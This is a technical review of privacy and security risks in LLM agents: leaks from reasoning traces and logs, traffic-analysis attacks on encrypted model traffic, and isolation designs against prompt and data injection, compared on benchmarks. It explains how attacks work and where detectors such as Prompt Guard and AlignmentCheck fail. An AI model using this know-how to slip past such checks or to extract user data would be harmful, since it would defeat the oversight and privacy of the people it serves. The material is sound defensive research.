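Others may still be able to read a reasoning trace that is hidden from the user. A firm that runs an open model on its own systems receives the trace as ordinary text. Its software may save the trace in a log, send it to a monitoring company or include it in the next request to the model. With a closed model, the company that runs it can still read the full trace, and the agent's software keeps an encrypted copy.

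Encryption has not always kept that copy of the reasoning private. When encrypted reasoning from one customer's account still worked in another's, someone with a leaked transcript might have been able to get a model to reveal what the reasoning contained. Several of Anthropic's newest models now prevent this.

Models can also reveal their reasoning in their answers. In tests by Green and colleagues, models continued reasoning in the answer about 5.6% of the time on average, and one did so 26.4% of the time. The researchers also asked models to repeat either their instructions or their reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the instructions did not.

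A reasoning trace can also retain data after the model loses access to the source. Otroshi Shahreza let models look up a record, removed it so that it remained only in their earlier reasoning, and then asked what they had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did.

Even a refusal can reveal what a model looked up. When asked whether another person had a mental health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused 75% of the time if the person had one and 25% of the time if not. In most of the remaining cases without a diagnosis, it answered no. The model checked the record before deciding whether to refuse, so a user could infer from a refusal that a diagnosis was more likely, without seeing any of the reasoning.

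### Credentials in stored logs

Logs can collect secrets from every other part of an agent's work and keep them long after the task ends. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched the logs of 45 of their own sessions with coding agents, recorded between April and October 2026. They found strings that resembled passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 of the sessions.

Only 208 of the 1,326 matches clearly had the form of an access token, and they contained just five different tokens, each stored about 40 times on average. These tokens may no longer have worked, but one working token may be enough for an intruder. Cleaning the logs would mean finding every copy, so cancelling the five tokens would be simpler once the owner knew which ones had leaked. Other teams may have more or fewer secrets in their logs, depending on how they store their keys.

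Cleaning the logs would not stop every credential leak. Khan and K S cite a large 2026 study of agent skills that found credentials can also leak through the skills' own code, which may run with access to them.

### Removing secrets, and what it costs

Khan and K S built a system, also called Soei, that removes secrets before it stores a record:

1. It keeps only permitted fields for each type of record. By default, it leaves out messages, prompts, reasoning, the text of commands and the output of tools.
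2. It searches the remaining text for strings that look like credentials and replaces them with placeholders that name the type of secret.
3. When someone exports the records, it replaces file names and locations with scrambled codes.

The resulting log was 20% of the size of the original and contained no recognisable credentials. The first step probably provides most of the protection. The second can catch only secrets with a familiar form, such as access tokens, so it would miss a remark about someone's health.

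The shortened log makes it harder to work out what went wrong. A manager can still tell that an agent edited a file and whether it ran any tests afterwards. But if a planted web page had misled the agent, the log would not contain the planted text, the reasoning that followed or the full command. Soei also makes its safer copy from logs that the coding tools have already saved, and those originals still contain the credentials until someone deletes them.

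Green and colleagues tested software that paused a model after it finished reasoning, replaced private details in the trace with placeholders, and then let the model answer. The proportion of appropriate details that models disclosed fell by about 8 percentage points on average, while the answers' privacy score rose by only about 3 points. Answers from three of the eight models became no more private. Two of those models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, apparently took the details from the original profile rather than from their reasoning.

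The 3 points measure only the effect on answers. Redaction also removed every private detail that the detector had recognised from the trace. If the aim is to protect stored traces, the software could wait until the model has answered and redact only the saved copy, which would not affect the agent's work. Developers would still lose information. If a placeholder replaced every account number in the bookkeeper's log, nobody could tell whether the agent had compared the right two numbers.

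Substitution can also happen before the model reads anything. Green and colleagues mention Papillon, a system that removes personal details before text goes to an outside model and restores them afterwards. An agent's software could do the same with the supplier's account number, giving the model a stand-in and putting the real number back when it runs the payment. The number would then stay out of the model's context, its reasoning and any log of the conversation. But the model could not notice that the number had too few digits, and it could notice a change from an earlier invoice only if the software gave different numbers different stand-ins.

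Passwords and access keys are easier to protect than account numbers, because an agent rarely needs to reason about them. The software that carries out the tool calls can store the key and add it when it makes the call. The attack that Lan and colleagues tested would then have found no key in the context, and the model could not have written one in its reasoning.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. Someone has to set up each service to work this way, and an agent investigating a failed login could not check whether the key was wrong. The arrangement also protects only the key, so an attacker who misleads the agent can still get it to misuse whatever the key gives access to. A coding agent that can run any command may also be able to print keys stored elsewhere on the same computer.

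## What can an observer learn from encrypted traffic and visible behaviour?

An internet provider, a company firewall or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can record the time, direction and size of each packet an agent sends or receives, and usually the name of the site at the other end. Unlike a router, they cannot read the agent's encrypted messages, but researchers have used such records to guess what a conversation is about, which agent a person is using and what question an agent is researching.

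### Why encrypted traffic forms patterns

Encryption disguises text but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(encrypted data) = size(original data) + C

where C is a small constant. Length matters because most services stream a model's answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If every token has its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the lengths of successive words. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct parts of answers. Some services send several tokens together, which hides the individual lengths, but the combined packets still vary in size. Timing is another clue, since some methods of speeding up a model produce easy words faster than hard ones.

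Tool calls create more obvious patterns. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded an agent that produced separate bursts of traffic as it searched the web and then summarised the results. Another agent, asked for a picture, sent a text description, paused, and then sent a large burst of data.

If the bookkeeper's agent runs on the firm's own computer, someone watching the office network would see it contact the mail service, send a larger request to the model's provider once the invoices are in its context, and later connect to the payment provider. The observer could conclude that the firm had probably paid somebody, but could not tell whom or how much.

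### Guessing a conversation's topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer between the user and the model's provider could identify conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on recognising 20 versions of the question that were not in the training data.

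The researchers scored the classifiers by precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of target conversations caught. A stricter alarm threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, on an Amazon model. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. On Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

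Most of the 100 questions were close paraphrases, so the test shows that an observer can recognise one narrow question in many wordings. It is weaker evidence that an observer can recognise a broad subject such as financial crime. The researchers also tested only single questions, not longer conversations. But their classifiers kept improving as they added training data, so a well-funded observer might get better results than they did.

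### Rare topics and false alarms

A classifier can do very well in a test and still be nearly useless for surveillance. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of conversations on a forbidden topic and 1% of all others. In a balanced test with 1,000 conversations of each kind, it would flag 950 correctly and 10 wrongly, so about 99% of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose an internet provider runs it on a million conversations, of which only 100 are on the topic. It catches 95 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of correct alarms is

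95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

An observer can reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold, but will then miss most target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that with one target conversation per 10,000 others, an observer could catch 5–20% of the targets on 17 of the 28 models with no false alarms. But they projected this from a test that, judging by their percentages, contained only about 2,340 background conversations. Even with no false alarms in that test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct, even if the observer caught 20% of the targets. The researchers also advise a conservative reading.

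Repeated observation would help the observer. In the hypothetical example, if one person in 10,000 regularly discusses the topic, a second alarm about the same person would raise the probability that they do from under 1% to almost one half. That assumes the classifier's errors are independent, and they may not be if someone often asks about a similar but innocent subject.

### Identifying the agent

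Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify which agent a person is using. The observer is again on the same Wi-Fi network or somewhere along the connection. The agents were 50 of the most popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that developers have given their own instructions and tools. OpenAI runs these agents on its servers, so the observer has to infer the tool calls from pauses and bursts in the traffic to the user's browser.

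The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each agent and kept 7,311 recordings. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slots, counted the packets and bytes travelling each way in each slot, and trained a neural network on the counts. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The average score was 0.866 when the user could only be using one of the 50 agents, and 0.848 when the user could also be using a different agent. When the observer recorded only the connection to ChatGPT, and not the browser's connections to other sites, the scores fell to 0.824 and 0.812.

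The test conditions favoured the observer because the prompts were designed to trigger each agent's special tools, and the researchers discarded short conversations that used none. Here too, the targets would probably be rarer in real traffic than in the test data, which included only 428 recordings of agents outside the chosen 50. More than 755,000 custom GPTs existed in October 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. They asked 49 people which agents they would use at work, then simulated the errors that AgentPrint would make in identifying those agents. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. But 33 of the 49 people belonged to just three groups, so naming those three every time would have been right 67% of the time. The result for simulated users is stronger, at 73.9%, compared with about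 52% for always naming the three largest groups.

### When prompts, models or visible traffic change

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested how well such attacks work when conditions change. Their benchmark contains 60,000 exchanges with ten models. The researchers ran small open models themselves rather than using cloud services, so the traffic was probably cleaner than what an internet provider would see.

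A classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. When the model was known, the responses alone were enough 67.4% of the time to identify which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, where guessing would give 16.7%. In another test, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, and a classifier identified the kind of task from the team's traffic with the model about 85% of the time.

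| Change | What the observer guesses | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around each prompt | Model | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Different randomness setting (temperature) | Model | 93.2% | 75.0–88.8% |
| 20 possible models instead of 5 | Model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Agents coordinate in a different way | Team's task | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| One agent's traffic visible instead of up to four | Team's task | 84.3–85.9% | 66.5–78.0% |

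The attacks weakened in every case but stayed far above chance. Some of the drops may overstate the protection, because an observer who knew about the new conditions could collect fresh examples and retrain. McDonald and Bar Or found that varying GPT-4o's temperature had no significant effect, perhaps because they trained a classifier at each setting.

### Padding, batching and added traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to each packet to disguise its length. Batching sends several tokens at once, and packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or evaluated all three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect, using real traffic for padding and simulations for the other two.

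| Measure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data, amount not measured |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives less smoothly |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

In the simulation, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models. The benefit was less consistent in real traffic. The attack still scored 99.1% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

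McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Their table is not enough to confirm this, because a drop of four or five points in the overall score doesn't show how many false alarms an observer would face when the topic is rare. Padding also leaves packet timing unchanged, so it would not hide a long pause while a tool runs. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the answer.

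When an agent works unattended, its software could wait for the complete answer instead of streaming it. This would hide the individual tokens with little drawback, since nobody is reading along, but an observer could still see the answer's total size and timing.

Cloudflare added random padding after the 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues. In response to Whisper Leak, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or had not replied by November 2025. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for reasons unrelated to security. All the scores for the 28 models predate the fixes.

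Protection also depends on how a company deploys a model. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common set-ups and found full defences in only one. They reconstructed conversations with medical and legal applications built on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, recovering about 70% of the information on average. Their attacker could use the same application and collect thousands of sample conversations to compare with the victim's traffic. The comparison would probably help less against a general assistant, whose users ask about anything.

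### The sites an agent visits

Some people run a research agent on their own computer for privacy. The agent's web requests then leave from that computer, so the internet provider can usually see which sites it visits, but not which pages. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70–140 sites for one question, in a short burst that is easy to distinguish from human browsing.

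They gave GPT-4o five examples that paired a list of visited sites with the question behind it, then asked it to reconstruct the questions behind other lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for describing the same kind of task but only 0.52 for having the same meaning. An observer would therefore often learn, for example, that someone was comparing treatments, but not which ones. For two agents that left sparser trails, the reconstructions scored 0.54 and 0.57 for the kind of task.

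The attack remained effective when 40% of the trail was hidden. It assumes that the observer can see site names, which encrypted name lookups and connection set-up could prevent. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the names from the internet provider but not from the VPN's operator. Jeong and colleagues also tried to weaken the attack by sending decoy questions and steering the agent towards general-purpose sites. Such measures made the attack 29% less effective on average and hardly affected the agent's work.

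### What an agent's choices reveal to a website

A website can learn about a user's question without watching the network. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (November 2026), Liang, Deng and colleagues studied an attacker who adds a link to a page the agent reads. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers references on several subjects. The agent opens the one it needs, and the site then offers narrower choices.

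Suppose the user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. The agent might choose a link about biological mechanisms over one about clinical outcomes, then one about immune response over one about how the disease develops. Each choice among k links reveals up to log₂ k bits, so a choice among four reveals at most two bits. The attacker inferred the right subject from 93.8% of observed choices among four links, but from only about half of those among sixteen. Several choices among a few links are therefore more useful to the attacker than one choice among many.

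Liang and colleagues tested four agents, including Codex, on three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Of 500 StackExchange questions, 94% left a usable trail, from which the attacker recovered the main concepts with an F1 score of 0.89. In a check on Codex with GPT-5.5 that also counted failed attempts, the score was 0.81. It fell to 0.10 when the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, so its choices must have supplied most of the information.

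The 94% figure depends on where the attacker's link appears. The researchers put it on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in preliminary runs. A real attacker would first have to get a link onto a page that the agent reads.

Liang and colleagues also adapted the two earlier attacks to their own agents and tasks. AgentPrint chose the right category for 43% of the forum questions and 16% of questions in longer dialogues. The attack based on site names had an F1 score of 0.73 on the forum questions and 0.08 on the dialogues. These figures are hard to compare with the original ones because the tasks and scoring differ, but they are a reason to doubt that the earlier results hold for longer conversations.

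Four existing defences against prompt injection lowered the new attack's F1 score by at most 0.03. One of them tracks where private data goes, but the agent sends no private text in this attack. It only follows a link relevant to its task, which the defences allow.

The researchers' defence downloads everything a page links to, regardless of what the user asked, and lets the agent choose among the stored copies. This lowered the attack's F1 score on the forum questions from 0.89 to 0.39, but required more than four times as many page downloads and about 30% more tokens. The attacker still recovered 91% of the true concepts, mixed with about two and a half times as many false ones. Someone who already knew a little about the user might be able to tell which were real.

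## Which isolation designs stop tampering, and at what cost?

Many of the defences described so far rely on a model or a filter to recognise untrustworthy text. Isolation designs limit what that text can do if the model or filter fails to recognise it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

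### A plan fixed in advance

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before the agent reads any outside data, and the software runs only those calls. If someone asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain, text planted in the calendar cannot add a call to the plan, but it can change the email's contents.

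The bookkeeper's agent would plan to search the inbox, read the firm's payment policy and make one payment. A malicious email could not get it to forward the inbox to a stranger. But the agent has not seen the invoice when it makes the plan, so it has to fill in the account number later, from whatever it reads.

A stricter version limits what the agent can learn from each document. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. An attacker can write a malicious file that the model counts as an invoice, but an ordinary fake invoice would achieve the same thing. This works for sorting documents, but a yes-or-no answer can't give the bookkeeper's agent the account number it needs.

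### A second model that cannot call tools

The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text. Ordinary software stores each of the quarantined model's answers under a name, such as ACCOUNT. The privileged model can then specify a payment to ACCOUNT without reading the stored value, which the software fills in when it makes the call.

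This keeps planted instructions away from the model that acts. But if a forged email misleads the quarantined model, ACCOUNT will contain the attacker's account number, and the software will send the money there even though the privileged model made the call the bookkeeper wanted. Without a record of where the value came from, the software has no basis for blocking the payment.

### Rules on tool calls

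*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. For example, a firm might allow payments only to accounts on its supplier list. The software blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so it can try something else.

Different tasks need different rules, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A planted email could mislead this model too, so a separate program that checks logical formulas compares each proposal with the existing rules. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the existing rules already allow, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, they need approval.

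In tests on GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks in either. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but the researchers had the software approve all of them to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the rule-writing model resisted the attacks, and the logical check contributed nothing to it. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

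### Separate environments

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates an agent's apps from one another, much as a phone does. Each app runs in its own process with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and, with the user's permission, gives it the data it needs. Apps cannot contact each other directly. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the user approves both the request and the reply. The hub has already made its own plan from the user's request, so it can warn the user when an app requests something unexpected.

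Isolating apps from one another and asking the user to approve exchanges between them would make it harder for a malicious email to fetch documents from the drive, or for a logging tool to collect another service's results. But Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within one app, such as an email that misleads the email app about an invoice. The design added less than 30% to the time taken by about three quarters of the test queries. Approvals also take up the user's time, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

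### Paying the invoice with CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan and two models with data-flow tracking. It labels each value by its origin, and anything derived from that value inherits the label. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs it. For the bookkeeper's request, the plan might be:

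```
emails  = search_inbox("paper supplier invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Which invoice is due?", emails, Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount,
           reference=invoice.number)
```

CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program after reading only the request and the tool descriptions.
2. The interpreter searches the inbox and stores both invoices as `emails`. It records where they came from and who may read them.
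3. The quarantined model reads `emails` and has to return a number, an amount and an account. It returns 1182, £2,340 and the account ending in 4471.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter gives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels to a rule, which answers allow or deny.

| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The search words | The bookkeeper's request | Trusted |
| `emails` | Outside senders | Untrusted |
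| `invoice.account` (4471) | The quarantined model's reading of the emails | Untrusted |
| `invoice.amount` (£2,340) | The same | Untrusted |
| `invoice.number` (1182) | The same | Untrusted |

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule for payments, under which neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data:

send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient untrusted ∨ amount untrusted)

This rule blocks the payment. It would stop an attacker's account number, but it also stops the genuine one, because both arrive by email.

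To allow the payment, the firm could label its own supplier list as trusted and have the plan take the account from there. The recipient would then pass the check, but the amount would still fail, so the firm would also have to loosen the rule. For example, it could accept amounts of up to £5,000 from emails if the recipient is trusted. A false invoice could then change how much the firm pays its supplier, but it could not send the money to anyone else.

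CaMeL also has a strict mode, which tracks influence through decisions. Suppose the plan pays an invoice only if an email describes it as overdue. In strict mode, the payment counts as influenced by the email even if the account and amount are both trusted.

### Letting the plan change

A CaMeL agent cannot revise its plan after it starts reading. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which allows such revisions. Software hides untrusted values in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern, but the model can choose to open one. Doing so makes the whole context untrusted, and the rules block any later action with serious consequences.

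FIDES has one label for integrity and another for confidentiality. If a value z derives from x and y, its label is the join of theirs:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Data that combines trusted and untrusted sources gets an untrusted integrity label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and when two sources are combined, the new label keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. One rule permits a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its inputs are trusted. Another permits sending data only if every recipient may read it.

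The quarantined model can also give the planner a yes-or-no answer, labeled as carrying at most one bit. A firm might let such an answer influence a payment, since one bit is too little to hold a planted instruction. But the answer could still be wrong, and if the planner uses it to choose between invoices 1179 and 1182, the firm could pay the wrong one.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES but no rules, 21 still succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening untrusted variables and acting on them. Adding rules stopped every attack. However, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

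The rules also blocked legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with labels and rules. In many of the banking failures, the rules worked as intended. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the rules blocked it from scheduling a payment once it had read the file.

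### What each design guarantees

The guarantees are narrower than "this agent is secure". They also hold only if the labels, rules and code are correct.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Text read later cannot add a tool call | The inputs of the planned calls |
| Dual-LLM | The model that chooses tool calls never reads untrusted text | False values in variables |
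| Progent | The set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval | Rules that were too broad from the start, harmful calls within the rules, and text answers |
| IsolateGPT | Apps exchange data only through the hub | Attacks within one app, and exchanges the user wrongly approves |
| CaMeL | Each tool call meets the rules for its inputs' labels | Anything the rules allow and, in normal mode, influence through decisions |
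| FIDES | Each tool call meets the rules, and secrets do not flow directly to outsiders | What an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of calls |

Between approvals, Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls can shrink or stay the same, but not grow (A(P⁰) ⊇ A(P¹) ⊇ A(P²), and so on). Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. Automatic approval, which they used in their main tests, makes the guarantee ineffective.

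For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two data stores, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and apply the same sequence of the agent's steps, g, to both. The parts an outsider can see must come out the same:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Here =_L means that the public parts are equal. The formula fixes the sequence g, so it does not cover what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of sequence. For example, a website operator can infer a user's question from the links the agent follows. The proof also treats the model as deterministic and excludes timing and packet sizes.

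Noninterference, a stronger property than explicit secrecy, also covers leaks through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent could take almost no action visible to outsiders after reading anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that explicit secrecy is weakest where data can steer the program, because a secret can leak efficiently that way. It proves a form of noninterference for agents written in its own small programming language. The guarantee concerns probabilities, because model outputs are random, and it does not cover what an observer learns from whether the program finishes.

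CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. They do not protect against a malicious tool description that the planner reads, or against a router that changes the plan after the model sends it. Signed responses could reveal the router's changes. Neither system carries labels from one task to the next, so a false fact from an email could come back from the agent's memory without its label. Proof-of-Execution Memory would help only if the false memory was that a check had been completed.

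### A test with 108 forged-data attacks

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues compared several of these designs on agents running GPT-5.2. They adapted AgentDojo to include 96 user tasks and 108 agent data injection attacks, in which planted text is made to look like trusted data. They also ran 935 ordinary attacks with planted instructions. The ordinary attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without a defence, so those results are little help in judging which defence is better. Success rates for the data injection attacks differed clearly between defences.

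| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from execution | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without labels | Dual-LLM only | 25.0% |
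| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds labels and rules | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks influence through decisions | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the forged-data attacks because they contained no suspicious instructions. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 attacks for a person to review but gave the right reason for only one. The agent's actions looked appropriate because it was doing what the user had asked. Progent stopped an attack only when a rule happened to restrict the forged value.

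The order of the middle rows means little. The three rates between 22% and 25% correspond to 24, 25 and 27 successful attacks, so the order could have changed if one or two attacks had gone differently.

CaMeL's normal mode did barely better than CaMeL without labels because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost its label. In the invoice example, this would happen in the second line of the plan, so the account number would reach the payment tool without the "untrusted" label and the rule would let it through. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% was measured with the bug present, and it's unclear how a repaired normal mode would perform.

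Strict mode stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks. When nobody attacked, the undefended agent completed 83 of 96 user tasks (86.5%), compared with 35 (36.5%) in strict mode. The agent completed 81.4% with Progent and 83.3% with the random tags, but these defenses let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL more favourably, reporting that it stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while maintaining comparable task performance. This result is for the original benchmark, where attackers plant instructions. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's rules to cover the agent's final answer, which may have blocked additional tasks. Their 36.5% figure should not be generalised to every setting, but CaMeL was the only defence in their comparison that stopped all the forged data.

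### Why good rules are hard to write

Whether a tool call is safe depends on the task. Sending an email may be what the user asked for in one task and a sign of data theft in another. Shi and colleagues point out that rules loose enough to allow every task block few attacks, while rules written for one task don't fit other tasks.

The right rule may also depend on information the agent has not yet read. When the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the paper supplier, the request does not include the account number. A rule written at that point can allow any account, which helps the attacker, or none, which stops the payment. If the agent proposes a narrower rule after reading the email, its account number comes from text an attacker could have written. The firm needs an independent source, such as its supplier list, and someone has to build and maintain such a source for each kind of decision.

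Having a language model write the rules saves work but introduces mistakes. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to identify the malicious tools without knowing which tools to trust. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed rules automatically with high accuracy.

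Some rules apply to a whole task, such as not paying a new account until someone has confirmed it by phone. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement that something must happen later. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the complete plan before anything runs, so that a problem isn't discovered after most of the work is done. It converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests each rule on every path. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and can revise the plan. But the diagram simplifies loops, so the check can reject a safe plan, and someone still has to know which rules the firm needs.

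### How labels spread

Labels become more restrictive as an agent works, which researchers call label creep. If the agent reads one email labeled untrusted, its summary of the email inherits that label, and so does a plan that uses the summary. The software usually has no way to determine which parts of the model's context influenced an output, so it treats all of them as if they did.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in teams of agents without using a language model. Each simulated agent kept the most restrictive label it had encountered and passed it on with everything it sent. To estimate how much work the rules might block, the researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

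The share of affected calls depended on how the agents were connected. With five working agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive ones, sending every message through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three, and letting every agent contact every other added nothing. Direct connections keep sensitive data away from agents that would only pass it on. But each connection needs monitoring, and connecting every pair takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for 20.

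Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped. None of these measures prevented label creep, even in the ideal arrangement, because labels never became less restrictive. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a usable system needs a way to relax labels. The simulation may overstate the problem for agents that can forget what they have read, but its results are consistent with those for the ordinary agent with labels in the FIDES tests.

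### Recovering the lost work

A secure agent can fail because its model handles variables clumsily, and better models reduce these failures. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks on GPT-4o and 68% on OpenAI's o1. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, likewise predicts that its design's performance penalty will shrink as models get better at planning.

Better planning helps less when the agent can't know what to do until it has read untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks in this group, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. An agent can do some of these tasks if its plan includes branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes a single plan with branches for what might appear on a screen, and a quarantined model reads the screen and reports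 what it shows. An attacker who controls the screen might still influence which branch the agent takes, so the design includes a check that aborts the task if it detects an attack.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that asks a person for help at better moments. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that the model can avoid opening a variable unnecessarily. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the rules will no longer stop that instruction.

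With o3-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals, averaging 19.2 across the benchmark against 36.8.

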